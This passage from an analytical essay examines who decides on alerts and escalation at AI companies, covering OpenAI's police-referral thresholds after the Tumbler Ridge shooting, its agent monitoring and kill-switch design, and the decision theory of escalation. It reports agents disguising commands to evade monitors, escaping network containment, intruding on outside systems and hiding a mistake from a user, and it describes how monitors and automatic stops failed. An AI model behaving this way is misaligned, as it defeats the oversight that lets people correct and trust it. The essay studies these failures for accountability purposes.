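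OpenAI's wording has also varied. Its spokeswoman told the Journal that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk" of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary wrote of "credible and imminent planning". The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard quotes a company statement that the account did not meet the threshold of a "credible or imminent plan". The switch between "and" and "or" may be a slip, but it would make a large difference in practice, because a believable plan for next year would qualify for referral only under "or". "Risk" is also broader than "planning", since a person can be dangerous before planning anything. OpenAI has not published the text its reviewers were using in June 2025, so the version they applied is unknown.

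The shooting happened eight months later and in a different place. If "imminent" means within days or weeks, whoever found no imminent danger in June may well have been right, and the fault was in the rule, which covered only the near future. Responsibility would then lie mainly with the people who wrote the central policy and chose that word. If they meant "imminent" more loosely, the fault lies with whoever applied it.

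OpenAI's lawyers told the court in November that none of the shooter's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. That is more relevant to whether anyone could have foreseen the actual attack than to the referral, because police can visit somebody who has written about attacking a mall without knowing that she will later choose a school. Based on the lawyers' figures for her daily use, reported by Infobae, she also wrote a large share of those messages after the ban, so the June reviewers could not have seen them.

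### What changed, and the claim that OpenAI would refer the account today

In her letter, O'Leary wrote that the company had revised its referral criteria "several months ago" with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Some of these experts now help assess difficult cases. The revision made the criteria more flexible about target, means and timing. She wrote that under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today.

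The letter still describes the threshold as an "imminent and credible risk". Under nearly the same wording, OpenAI banned the account without a referral in 2025 and says it would make a referral in 2026. OpenAI changed how much a reviewer may infer and who is available to advise.

There are reasons to be careful with O'Leary's claim, which came sixteen days after the shooting. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that ministers had left their meeting with OpenAI that week disappointed at the lack of concrete changes, and that the justice minister was threatening legislation. By then, anyone at OpenAI who read the chats would have known what their author had done. A fairer test would be to remove the names, mix the June chats with those of other users banned for violent content, and give them all to reviewers who had never heard of the case.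 O'Leary doesn't mention such a test.

If the revision took place several months before the letter, the new criteria were probably in force before 10 February, while the June case remained closed in OpenAI's records. Nobody seems to have gone back to it. Front-line reviewers deal with new alerts and would have had no reason to, so reopening old cases was a job for the people who changed the criteria.

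On 4 March, Solomon asked OpenAI to apply the new standards to previously flagged cases and report any it had missed to the RCMP. In a statement quoted in Ernst's *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*, he said Altman had confirmed the company was doing so. An OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit, according to *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Altman also agreed to set up a direct contact with the RCMP and to assess how Canadian experts in privacy, mental health and law enforcement could help review high-risk cases.

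### The case for restraint

OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause a person and their family. Staff were arguing about this tradeoff months before the shooting, which suggests the company didn't invent it afterward as an excuse.

A later Journal investigation, summarised in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, describes a meeting in the summer of 2025. Staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal went through about ten cases to work out criteria for referral. The investigators wanted to notify the authorities far more often than the 15 to 30 times a year then typical. The legal team argued for more privacy, reportedly echoing views Altman had expressed inside the company. The company was concerned that over-enforcement could also do harm,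 for instance when officers arrive unannounced at a young person's home. It is unclear whether Van Rootselaar's account was among the ten cases.

Two of the cases in Mint's summary involve possible school shootings. OpenAI had contacted the police about a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning one with ChatGPT. Staff debated the case of a teenager in Texas who role-played shooting his teachers and classmates, and who uploaded pictures of himself with a gun and a map of his school. The company's leaders decided not to refer him to the police. As far as employees know, he has not committed any violence.

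Many readers will find the Texas boy's chats more alarming than anything reported from Van Rootselaar's first account, because they included a photograph of a gun and the layout of a school he attended. If OpenAI had referred him, armed officers might have questioned a boy who was never going to hurt anyone, or they might have found him help he badly needed. We can't tell which from the fact that he has done nothing since. His case shows that even a careful reader can't reliably identify future killers from their chats, which is why the lawyers worry about false alarms.

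Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that lower, mandatory reporting standards could harm privacy, and that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them. Amber Mac, a Canadian technology commentator, replied in BetaKit that the comparison with email fails because chatbots are designed to be agreeable and persuasive. Geist's argument is strongest against a law that would require companies to start reading users' conversations. By June 2025, OpenAI was already scanning conversations and its staff had read the ones from this account, so some privacy had already been lost and the remaining question was whether to tell the police. But a lower threshold for referral would probably lead a company to read more conversations, if only to protect itself, most of them from harmless people.

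OpenAI's privacy policy in force in June 2025 for users outside Europe and the United States allowed the company to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public, as Tom's Hardware points out, but did not require it to do so.

### What one case can show about a threshold

The public knows about this account because its owner killed eight people. If she had lost interest in guns that autumn, this would have been another closed case, and the same decision might have been a good example of respecting a troubled teenager's privacy.

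A single missed case doesn't show how far a company should have lowered its threshold for referring users to the police. In a hypothetical example, a company bans 1,000 users a year for violent conversations and refers the 20 most alarming cases to the police, and one of the other 980 users later kills someone. If the killer's chats were the 25th most alarming, five more referrals would have included them. If they were the 600th, the company would also have had to refer hundreds of people who were no danger to anyone.

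OpenAI could supply some of the missing numbers through the review that Solomon requested, which would show how many old cases OpenAI would have referred to the police under the new criteria. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, at least 25 times the old yearly rate if both figures count the same kind of referral. The public still does not know how many of those referrals led the police to a real danger.

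This single case is enough to show that closing a review with a ban is not always safe when the danger does not look imminent. The ban did not keep the user off ChatGPT, and the email announcing it alerted her that someone had noticed without alerting anyone who could check on her. Any banned user can open another account, so this weakness exists however rare such users are.

It is much harder to say whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, as the lawsuits claim. The police already knew Van Rootselaar and had once taken guns out of the house. The chats would have given them a reason to go back, and perhaps to ask whether the guns had been returned, but we can only speculate about what they would have done with the answer.

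## What company rules assign to each level

OpenAI has not named the person who let the hacking test continue on 27 June 2026, or the person who decided in 2025 not to tell Canadian police about the account in Tumbler Ridge. Its published rules are the next best guide to who could have made those decisions, but OpenAI has since rewritten many of those rules.

The table lists who holds each of five decision rights. "Not stated" means the information is missing from OpenAI's published documents, and "not examined" means the company documents were outside this comparison.

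| Decision right | User alerts at OpenAI | Agent alerts at OpenAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss an alert | Trained reviewers at the first stage | Safety, security and research teams on call, for the most severe alerts; the employee using the agent, for some paused sessions; otherwise not stated | Not examined |
| Stop the activity | Reviewers could ban accounts in 2025; who does so now is not stated | On-call responders, researchers or monitoring software | Not examined |
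| Pass the case up | Trained reviewers at the first stage | Monitoring software or any employee | Not examined |
| Tell an outsider | The company notifies the police; who decides is not stated | Not stated; OpenAI promised in August 2026 to clarify it | Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure in emergencies; otherwise not examined |
| Change the rule | Not stated in the published process | Senior safety, legal and executive staff can propose changes to the public framework; who sets alert thresholds is not stated | Not examined |

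OpenAI's rules are most specific about stopping agents and vaguest about telling outsiders, even though whether to tell an outsider was the decision at issue in both the Tumbler Ridge and Medicare cases.

### User alerts: from one small team to several stages

OpenAI published the older description of user alerts, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), two months after it banned the Tumbler Ridge account. The company wrote that it sent the conversations of users who were planning to harm others to a small team trained in its usage policies and authorized to act, including by banning accounts. If these reviewers decided that a case put other people in imminent and serious physical danger, the company wrote, "we may refer it to law enforcement".

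In that sentence, the reviewers make the finding, but an unspecified "we" makes the referral. This wording fits the press reports that staff took the Tumbler Ridge account to the company's leaders. It is weak support, though, because it comes from a public blog post rather than the instructions reviewers used.

In the same post, OpenAI said it was not referring any self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. The rule left reviewers no discretion, even if one read that a user had just taken an overdose and thought an officer could reach the house in time. If the user died, the people who adopted the rule would bear more responsibility than the reviewer who followed it.

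By April 2026, OpenAI's process had more stages. Software flags an account or a conversation, using tools that range from lists of blocked terms to AI models that reason about what a user wrote. Trained staff then read the conversation in context. They can find that the user broke the rules or may commit violence, send the case for more detailed review, lower its priority, or dismiss it. If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and rate the overall risk using structured criteria. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Once a risk to others counts as imminent and credible, OpenAI writes, "we notify law enforcement".

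Under the 2025 wording, "may refer", someone could accept that a threat was imminent and still decide against calling the police. The 2026 wording, "notify", removes that choice, so the only discretion left is in deciding whether the risk is imminent and credible. OpenAI does not identify who decides that. The structured criteria should make two investigators' ratings of the same user more alike, though the flexible criteria for the last step, referral, may undo some of that consistency.

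OpenAI can alert parents on much weaker evidence than it needs to alert the police. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may notify the parent once software and trained reviewers have both detected "possible signs of acute distress". The parent receives only the information needed to support the child. The lower threshold is reasonable because a mistaken message to a parent usually does less harm than a mistaken visit from armed officers.

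OpenAI's published process makes wrongful bans easier to correct than wrongly dismissed alerts. OpenAI reviews appeals from banned users. Nobody appeals when a reviewer dismisses a dangerous conversation, because the user is the only outsider who knows about it. OpenAI may check samples of dismissed cases internally, but it doesn't mention this in its description of the process. A reviewer who learned about her mistakes only through appeals would hear about wrongful bans but almost never about wrongful dismissals, which could gradually make her more lenient.

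### Agent alerts before the August reforms

OpenAI was monitoring some of its own agents well before the Hugging Face intrusion. In March 2026, it reported that an AI model was checking 99.9% of its internal coding traffic (the work that agents do on employees' software) for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour the developers did not intend. The monitor could read everything the agent saw and did, including its written reasoning. OpenAI sent the more severe cases to a person within 30 minutes. The monitor had caught agents disguising commands to evade monitoring and trying to upload files to the public internet.

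These closely resemble what the agents in the hacking tests did that summer, but the monitoring had concentrated on coding rather than on research runs. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, that it had focused on the uses it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which a model could use tools. This was a decision about responsibility, because whoever chose where the monitors would run also chose which agents' behaviour a reviewer would be asked to judge.

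OpenAI tried a different arrangement for an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a monitor can pause the model's session and alert the employee using it. The employee examines what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

The front-line reviewer here is the person whose work the alert interrupted. They know what they asked the model to do, which an on-call engineer might need hours to find out. But they also want the task finished, so someone who has waited two days for a result will be tempted to accept an innocent explanation. OpenAI doesn't mention a second person who checks the decision to resume. Still, the session stops before anyone has to make a judgement, whereas on 27 June the test kept running while people decided what to do.

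### The August 2026 plan

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI proposed changes to every stage of handling an agent alert. The company was developing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a set response for each level of severity. The list would include agents coordinating without authorisation, trying to get round a boundary, or defeating another company's security controls. The protocol would also cover misbehaviour that an employee noticed without an alert. OpenAI would specify which teams must respond to an incident and clarify which decisions they could make.

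Most of these measures were still planned, but the paging system already existed. It connects the monitors to security and research staff at all hours, and OpenAI aims to send a notice within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another half hour to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity. Even if everyone meets these targets, an agent could keep acting for almost an hour after the first sign of trouble.

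People see only a small part of what the monitors examine. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass possible problems to slower, more thorough AI investigators, and only a likely violation of a critical security boundary produces the highest-priority alert. According to OpenAI, the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

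In August, OpenAI required this monitoring for reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its results) and for evaluations, whenever either involved tools and a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model then in development, it required monitoring for every use with tools. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments that used tools.

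The plan includes separate thresholds for containing a problem immediately, correcting it while training continues, and correcting it before the next run, so a serious alert does not always have to end a training run. The people who set these thresholds will decide in advance much of what an on-call engineer would otherwise have to decide.

### One ambiguous alert under the 30-minute rule

At 03:00, a monitor pages the on-call teams at a hypothetical company that has copied OpenAI's rule. An agent in a training run has fetched a web page, although the run should have no internet access. The page may have come from a stored copy inside the company's network, which would be harmless, or someone may have approved an exception for this run. By 03:30, the engineer on call has found an approval for a similar run the week before, but the researcher who signed it is not answering his phone. The engineer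 thinks the alert is about 80% likely to be false.

If her instruction were to stop any run that poses an imminent risk, she would probably let this one continue, because a one-in-five chance that an agent has fetched one forbidden page is hard to call an imminent risk. Under the 30-minute rule she pauses it, because an 80% chance that the alert is false is not conclusive. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the 30-minute rule shifts the burden of proof from showing that the run is dangerous before stopping it to showing that the alert is false before letting it continue.

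Under the first instruction, the researcher's silence would have kept his run going. Now he loses a night's training by staying silent, so he has a reason to record his approval next time where the on-call staff can find it. The loss falls on the person best placed to supply the missing information. The rule also protects the engineer, who can point to it if the alert turns out to be false.

This leads to many unnecessary pauses. If her estimate is typical and she receives ten such alerts, she will pause eight harmless runs to catch two escapes. That may well be justified when an escaped agent can break into another company, but a team that loses eight nights' work to false alarms will put pressure on whoever decides what counts as a severe alert.

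In August 2026 OpenAI was also applying the principle on a larger scale. After the intrusion, it had stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with their workloads until the new requirements were met, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

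The 30-minute rule applies only to the most severe alerts, so whether it applies depends on the software and the people who configure it. The port sweep on 27 June might not have qualified. It is also unclear what makes an alert false. The June responders established that the sweep came from a hacking test, so if the alert meant "there may be an intruder", it was false and the test could continue. But if it meant "an agent is moving through the network", it was true, and the rule would have required a pause even though the responders thought the behaviour acceptable.

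The three teams might also disagree, as the research team may be keener than the others to keep its experiment running. OpenAI writes that paged responders have the option to end an experiment, which suggests that one person can do so alone, but it expects "those teams" to make the pause, as if they would decide together. OpenAI does not explain who settles a dispute, or whether an engineer who fails to pause in time has broken a rule or only fallen short of an expectation.

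Perhaps the largest gap in the rules is who may restart a run. If the researcher in the example wakes at 07:00, says that he approved the access and resumes the run himself, the burden of proof has lasted three and a half hours. The hasty restart of the hacking tests in July showed that this decision can have serious consequences. The plan lists restarts among the decision rights that OpenAI intended to clarify.

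### Who can change the rules or overrule a safety team

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains the company's clearest published procedure for changing a rule. OpenAI (2026) released it on 28 May to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from several departments, can propose changes. So can the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and senior executives. The legal department oversees the process. Two boards oversee important changes, and OpenAI commits to publishing its reasons for those changes within 30 days.

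Front-line reviewers and on-call engineers are not on that list, although they are likely to be the first to notice that a rule doesn't work. They can presumably ask a manager to raise the problem. But the procedure is irrelevant to most of their work, because the framework concerns severe harm, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does a billion dollars' worth of damage. The Tumbler Ridge shooting was far below that scale. Responsibility for the referral criteria is less well documented. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department define them, but this was in response to a lawsuit, not in a published procedure.

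OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses dangerous capabilities and safeguards under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on new risks of severe harm. It makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who can decline them. Above the leaders, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. In November, OpenAI wrote that its decisions on whether protections are sufficient at each stage of a model's development "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, but it did not promise that they would be.

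Neither body could settle an argument between two on-call teams at 03:30. An investigator who wants to refer a user to the police and is refused has even less guidance, because OpenAI's description of its review stages does not identify who can overrule her or who would hear her appeal. Even if a court accepts the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs' claim that the global affairs team overruled the investigators, the published description would not show whether that team had the authority to do so.

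Other companies have also written down who oversees their safety commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability among the features these policies share, meaning plans for internal and external oversight of how well a company carries out its policy. The policies also share a commitment to halt development if a model becomes dangerous before the company has protections in place. Senior people can spend weeks discussing a decision about a whole model's future. An engineer at Google DeepMind who has half an hour to review one suspicious log needs a more specific rule. METR also notes that each company's policy is distinct, so OpenAI's division of responsibility may not be typical.

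Anthropic's privacy policy has the same limitation as OpenAI's statement about notifying the police. Its emergency exception depends on what the company reasonably believes. That protects Anthropic if a user complains, but it leaves unclear whether a reviewer's own belief is enough or a lawyer has to share it.

### The stop that failed on 20 September

A published rule is not evidence that staff follow it. An incident on 20 September, 25 days after the technical report appeared, publicly tested OpenAI's rule. An agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post when it got round the network restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's account, as reported in DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, the agent received a reply at 09:50 and the monitoring system raised a highest-priority alert at 10:02. A human reviewer acknowledged the alert at 10:05, but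 the run continued until 12:34.

The alert was correct, so nobody could have properly shown it to be false. Under the 30-minute rule, the run should have stopped by about 10:35.

OpenAI had intended the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and the company ended it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Dalmacija Danas' *OpenAI zaustavio rad na najnaprednijim AI modelima*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) described this as a failure of the company's kill switch. OpenAI admitted that the incident had exposed weaknesses in its response procedures as well as its network. The reviewer may have acknowledged the alert and assumed that the software had already ended the run, tried to stop it and struggled, or waited for somebody else to decide, and the published times fit all three possibilities. In the first case, giving the software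 the right to stop the agent would have made a person less likely to use the same right.

Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the company's review found a misunderstanding in some earlier cases. When agents failed to get the information they wanted, this was taken as a sign that they had not reached the outside at all, although their requests had gone out. A responder with the same misunderstanding could follow the 30-minute rule, conclude that a true alert was false, and let the run continue. The rule depends on responders knowing what would prove an alert false, which they may not know for new kinds of agent behaviour.

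In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job's access to an AI model. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the model stops producing output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and that a monitoring system can give this instruction without any human decision. A researcher can also give it, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

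How the system handles failures matters more than the 35 seconds. In September the automatic stop failed and the agent kept going. Now, if Control Room becomes unavailable, every request for model output is blocked, so the work stops. OpenAI also requires an approved safety case (a documented argument that the work is safe enough) for any research job that uses agents, so researchers have to justify a job before it starts as well as after an alert.

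CIOL points out that someone or something must still decide to intervene before the 35 seconds begin. OpenAI has not published how often Control Room has ended a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. Those figures would show whether the monitors now decide most stops, with people mainly reviewing them afterwards.

### Warning outsiders about an agent

When an agent has affected somebody else's system, the rules favour waiting to warn the owner. The governance framework places external reporting after investigation and mitigation, which may help explain the delay in warning Services Australia. OpenAI considers whether the law requires a report and whether any other outreach is "advisable", but it does not specify how much it needs to know before it warns the owner.

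OpenAI's categories did not cover a case in the spring of 2026, when its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Company officials knew and chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters investigation described in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI later explained that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It said only after the press coverage that it would write criteria for unauthorised activity that falls short of a security breach.

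The officials may have applied the existing definition correctly, but it concerned security, and they used it to decide whether the public should know. Because no rule covered the case, anyone who wanted to disclose it would have had to argue for an exception.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, any employee can flag an incident, and the company's senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether it needs further investigation. A front-line reviewer can therefore report an incident through the framework but has no authority to decide whether it is investigated further.

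Publication deadlines depend on how complicated the case is. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may need to notify a third party, have no fixed timetable. The public could therefore learn within six business days that a model hid a mistake from its user, while an incident involving a break-in at another company could stay unpublished for as long as the investigation takes. OpenAI could warn that company privately in the meantime, but the reported terms set no deadline for the warning.

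## Theory: thresholds, staged review and blame

OpenAI asks staff to judge whether a threat is "imminent and credible", or whether an alert is "conclusively" false, but sets no probability for either standard. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, can be used to calculate that probability from the harm of acting on a false alert and the harm of dismissing a real one. Someone in the organisation still has to decide how serious each harm is, and a reviewer who fears blame may weigh them quite differently.

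### The probability that justifies action

Suppose a front-line reviewer can either pass an alert up or dismiss it, and let p be the probability that the danger is real. Passing up a harmless case costs the organisation F, the cost of a false alarm, which includes the escalation officer's time and any disruption that follows. Dismissing a real danger costs it an extra M. On average, then, passing the case up costs (1 − p)F and dismissing it costs pM. She should pass it up when

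pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to p > F/(F + M).

If F is 1 and M is 500, the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2%. A reviewer who is 99% sure that an alert is harmless should still escalate it, because a 1% chance of danger is about five times the threshold.

M counts only the extra harm from a miss, because catching a danger rarely prevents all the harm. In a medical example, *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* assigns a harm of 95 to an undetected disease, 15 to a detected one and 5 to an unneeded intervention. M is therefore 80, and the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. If acting would change nothing, M is zero and no probability is high enough to justify acting. The dispute over whether the police could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting therefore bears on the referral decision as well as on compensation.

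Reviewers often have a third option, which is to stop the activity at once. Doctors similarly choose between withholding treatment, ordering a test and treating immediately. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for this choice, one for testing and one for treating without a test. For an agent alert, suppose pausing a harmless run does 25 units more harm than passing the case up, and leaving a dangerous run going while the officer reads about it does 100 units of harm. The same formula gives a second threshold of 25/125, or 20%. The reviewer should dismiss the alert if the probability that the run is dangerous is below 0.2%, pass the case up if it is between 0.2% and 20%, and pause the run first if it is above 20%.

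A reviewer can't tell a 0.2% chance of danger from a 0.1% chance by reading a log. To make the formula useful, someone has to convert it into signs the reviewer can see, such as a login to an outside address. That takes records of many past alerts and their outcomes, which the people who set central policy are able to collect but a reviewer on shift is not.

### Choosing the costs is a policy judgment

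The formula's arithmetic is uncontroversial, but people can disagree about the numbers that go into it. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues, who worked out similar thresholds for medical treatment, point out that the values of clinicians and patients determine where the threshold lies. A doctor can at least ask the patient, who will bear the consequences of both kinds of error. When an alert concerns a user, a false alarm harms the user and a missed danger harms somebody else, and the reviewer can't consult either of them.

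Two reviewers can read the same conversation, agree that there is a 1% chance of violence, and still make different decisions. If one thinks a missed danger is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, her threshold for escalating is 0.2%, so she passes the case up. If the other worries more about privacy and puts the ratio at 20, his threshold is about 5%, so he dismisses it. Both have read the evidence correctly, but they disagree about how much intrusion on harmless people is acceptable to prevent one attack. A rule to escalate "credible" threats leaves each of them to settle that question alone.

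One can also use the formula to work backwards from a rule to the values it implies. A reviewer who takes "credible" to mean "more likely than not" has a threshold of 50%, and so treats a missed attack as no worse than a false alarm. Few people would defend that if asked directly. An engineer who needs to be 99% sure that an alert is false before letting a run continue treats a missed attack as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

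There is a reasonable case for leaving some of this to reviewers. A missed danger does more harm in some systems than in others, and the engineer on call may be the only person who knows that an agent has reached a hospital's network rather than an empty test server. The people who set central policy could allow for this by rating the harm separately for each kind of target. They would still decide how much a hospital matters, while the reviewer would decide whether the address belongs to one.

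### How personal blame moves the threshold

So far the reviewer has weighed the consequences of a mistake as the organisation does, but she also faces consequences of her own. If she wakes an officer for nothing, he may complain to her manager the next morning. If she dismisses a real danger, the harm falls mostly on other people, and months may pass before anyone traces it to her, if anyone ever does.

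Suppose a missed danger is nine times as bad for the reviewer personally as a false alarm. Her own threshold is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The organisation wants to see every case with more than a 0.2% chance of being real, but she dismisses everything between 0.2% and 10%. A case with a 5% chance is at 25 times the organisation's threshold but only half of hers. She can behave this way without being lazy or dishonest, and she may sincerely call it common sense.

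Her employer can bring her threshold down to 0.2% by raising her penalty for a missed danger from 9 to 500, or by cutting her penalty for a false alarm from 1 to about 0.02. Raising the penalty for missed dangers means punishing her severely for a rare mistake she may have had little chance of avoiding. Cutting the penalty for false alarms mostly requires managers to stop complaining about them, and legal safe harbours can reduce the part that comes from lawsuits.

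If an employer does both, the reviewer has reason to escalate too many alerts. If her personal loss is 0.02 for a false alarm and 500 for a miss, she should escalate any alert with more than a 0.004% chance of being real, which in many alert systems would be nearly all of them.

### Crying wolf

Banks are the best-studied example of this kind of over-reporting. They have to tell the authorities about transactions that might be money laundering, and the authorities can fine them for failing to report one but not for reporting an honest customer. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models the resulting over-reporting mathematically.

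In the model, a bank pays to monitor a transaction and receives an imperfect signal, high or low, of whether it is criminal. The bank then decides whether to report the transaction. The government sees whether the bank reported it, but not the signal, and chooses how hard to investigate. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

The bank reports a low-signal transaction if the expected fine for not reporting it exceeds the cost of filing. If, to use invented numbers, 1% of low-signal transactions are criminal, the government uncovers a tenth of unreported crimes, and a report costs $20 to file, then the expected fine is a thousandth of the nominal one. Any fine above $20,000 therefore makes it cheaper to report everything. But when the bank reports everything, its reports carry no information. The government prosecutes no more laundering than if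 the bank had reported nothing, and the bank has also paid for monitoring and filing. Very small fines fail too, because the bank doesn't monitor. Prosecutions are highest at fines in between.

Takáts concludes, unexpectedly, that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates more when the harm is greater, so a bank is already more likely to be penalized for a miss. Similarly, if outsiders start examining every missed alert after a serious incident at an AI company, the company may need to soften its own penalties for misses, or its reviewers will escalate every alert.

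The evidence for the model is suggestive. The number of suspicious activity reports from US banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Fines rose steeply, while prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. Many other things changed in those years, especially after the attacks of September 2001, and Takáts calls the evidence scattered. Even so, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues treat crying wolf as a crucial shortcoming that anti-money-laundering rules have to fix. However, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections and found that inspections led to more reports, and not only to more low-quality ones. Pressure from inspectors, at least, can evidently produce useful reports as well as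 defensive ones.

Takáts assumes that a short report can't convey everything the bank knows. This is also true of a two-line summary of an AI alert sent to an escalation officer, and probably of a referral to the police. He also assumes that nobody can later reconstruct what the bank saw, but an AI company keeps the agent's log or the user's conversation, so a manager can check whether an escalation was reasonable. The company can therefore discourage careless escalations as well as careless dismissals. The police usually can't check a company's referrals this way, so defensive over-reporting is a greater danger there, especially if courts punish companies only for the referrals they didn't make.

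Takáts's main remedies are lower fines, a period free of fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report, since every extra report makes the others less informative. Asking an on-call engineer for three sentences on why a case worries her works in a similar way to the fee, and is more sensible than charging her for waking a colleague.

### What two stages of review catch and lose

Escalating cases helps only if the next person can handle them. In a hypothetical example, a company's monitors raise 100,000 alerts in a year, of which 10 concern real dangers. The front-line reviewers escalate 90% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms. The escalation officers act on 80% of the real cases they receive and 5% of the false alarms.

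| | Real dangers | False alarms | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts raised | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| Left after front-line review | 9 | about 2,000 | 0.4% |
| Left after the escalation officers | about 7 | about 100 | 7% |

Two fairly accurate stages have reduced 100,000 alerts to 107 cases. The first stage kept 90% of the real dangers and the second kept 80% of those, so 28% have been lost. A third stage as good as the first would lose a tenth of the real dangers that remain.

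An officer who reads only the alerts that the front line escalates can't recover a real case that the front line dismissed. He can remove false alarms, but he can also dismiss real cases by mistake. The company could instead have two people read every alert and let either of them raise the alarm. With the same error rates, they would miss only 2% of the real dangers, but they would read 200,000 alerts between them and act on nearly 7,000 false ones.

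Wrongly dismissed alerts are hard to catch afterwards. The front line dismissed about 98,000 alerts, and one of them was real. An auditor who rereads 1,000 of the dismissals at random has roughly a 1% chance of finding it.

These figures assume that reviewers and officers make mistakes independently, so that officers are as accurate on the cases they receive as they would be on all 100,000. That is unlikely to be exactly true, because the harmless alerts that fool a reviewer tend to look dangerous and may fool an officer too. In the worst case, all 2,000 would. Shared mistakes about real dangers matter less in this arrangement. If the officer would also have missed the one real case the reviewer missed, 8 real cases pass both stages instead of 7. Shared mistakes about real dangers matter far more where either person can raise the alarm, and the share of missed dangers could rise from 2% to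 10%.

The more worrying failure occurs when an officer sees only a reviewer's summary, such as a note that a login "looks like a test artefact", and so no longer makes a separate judgment. If this lowered his catch rate from 80% to 50%, the company would miss more than half of its real cases, despite formally having two levels of review.

### When many people contributed

The arithmetic can show where an organisation loses cases, but not whom to blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the result. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he rejects blaming only the organisation, because doing so treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent. He holds people responsible when their act or omission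 helped cause the outcome and they didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion.

He accepts few excuses. He rejects "someone else would have done the same" because it would excuse everybody if it excused one person. Ignorance is an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent, and an executive who didn't foresee a particular mistake is still responsible if he should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. An official who says she had no choice usually had choices but disliked them.

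By these standards, OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June can't escape responsibility by pointing out that other engineers would also have let the hacking test run. The incident leaders who approved or allowed the July restart can say they didn't know about the message board, but that excuses them only if it was reasonable not to ask what the June responders had found. Responsibility for central policy depends on whether the people who set it should have expected agents with some safeguards switched off to attack the wrong machines. It seems fair to expect that foresight from people who commission hacking tests, even if nobody could have predicted a message board in a package store.

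Thompson accepts that the blame fairly assigned to individuals may fall short of the harm. He therefore wants organisations to appoint named overseers with a duty to find and fix flaws in the organisation's structure, so that it is clear whom to blame if the overseers fail to do so. The overseers must be independent and well informed, and he admits that these requirements conflict, since the people who know most about an organisation often depend on it.

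Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, object that it is "too quick" to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in principle. In later work, they distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. This distinction fits the OpenAI case well. The on-call staff may be responsible for the advice to continue, whoever failed to pass on the news of the message board may be responsible for the leaders' ignorance, and whoever allowed the restart may be responsible for the agents' return to the internet. Asking who was responsible for "the Hugging Face intrusion" makes it look as if nobody was, when responsibility is probably fragmented. Thompson similarly recommends describing outcomes as specifically as possible.

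### Discretion at the front line

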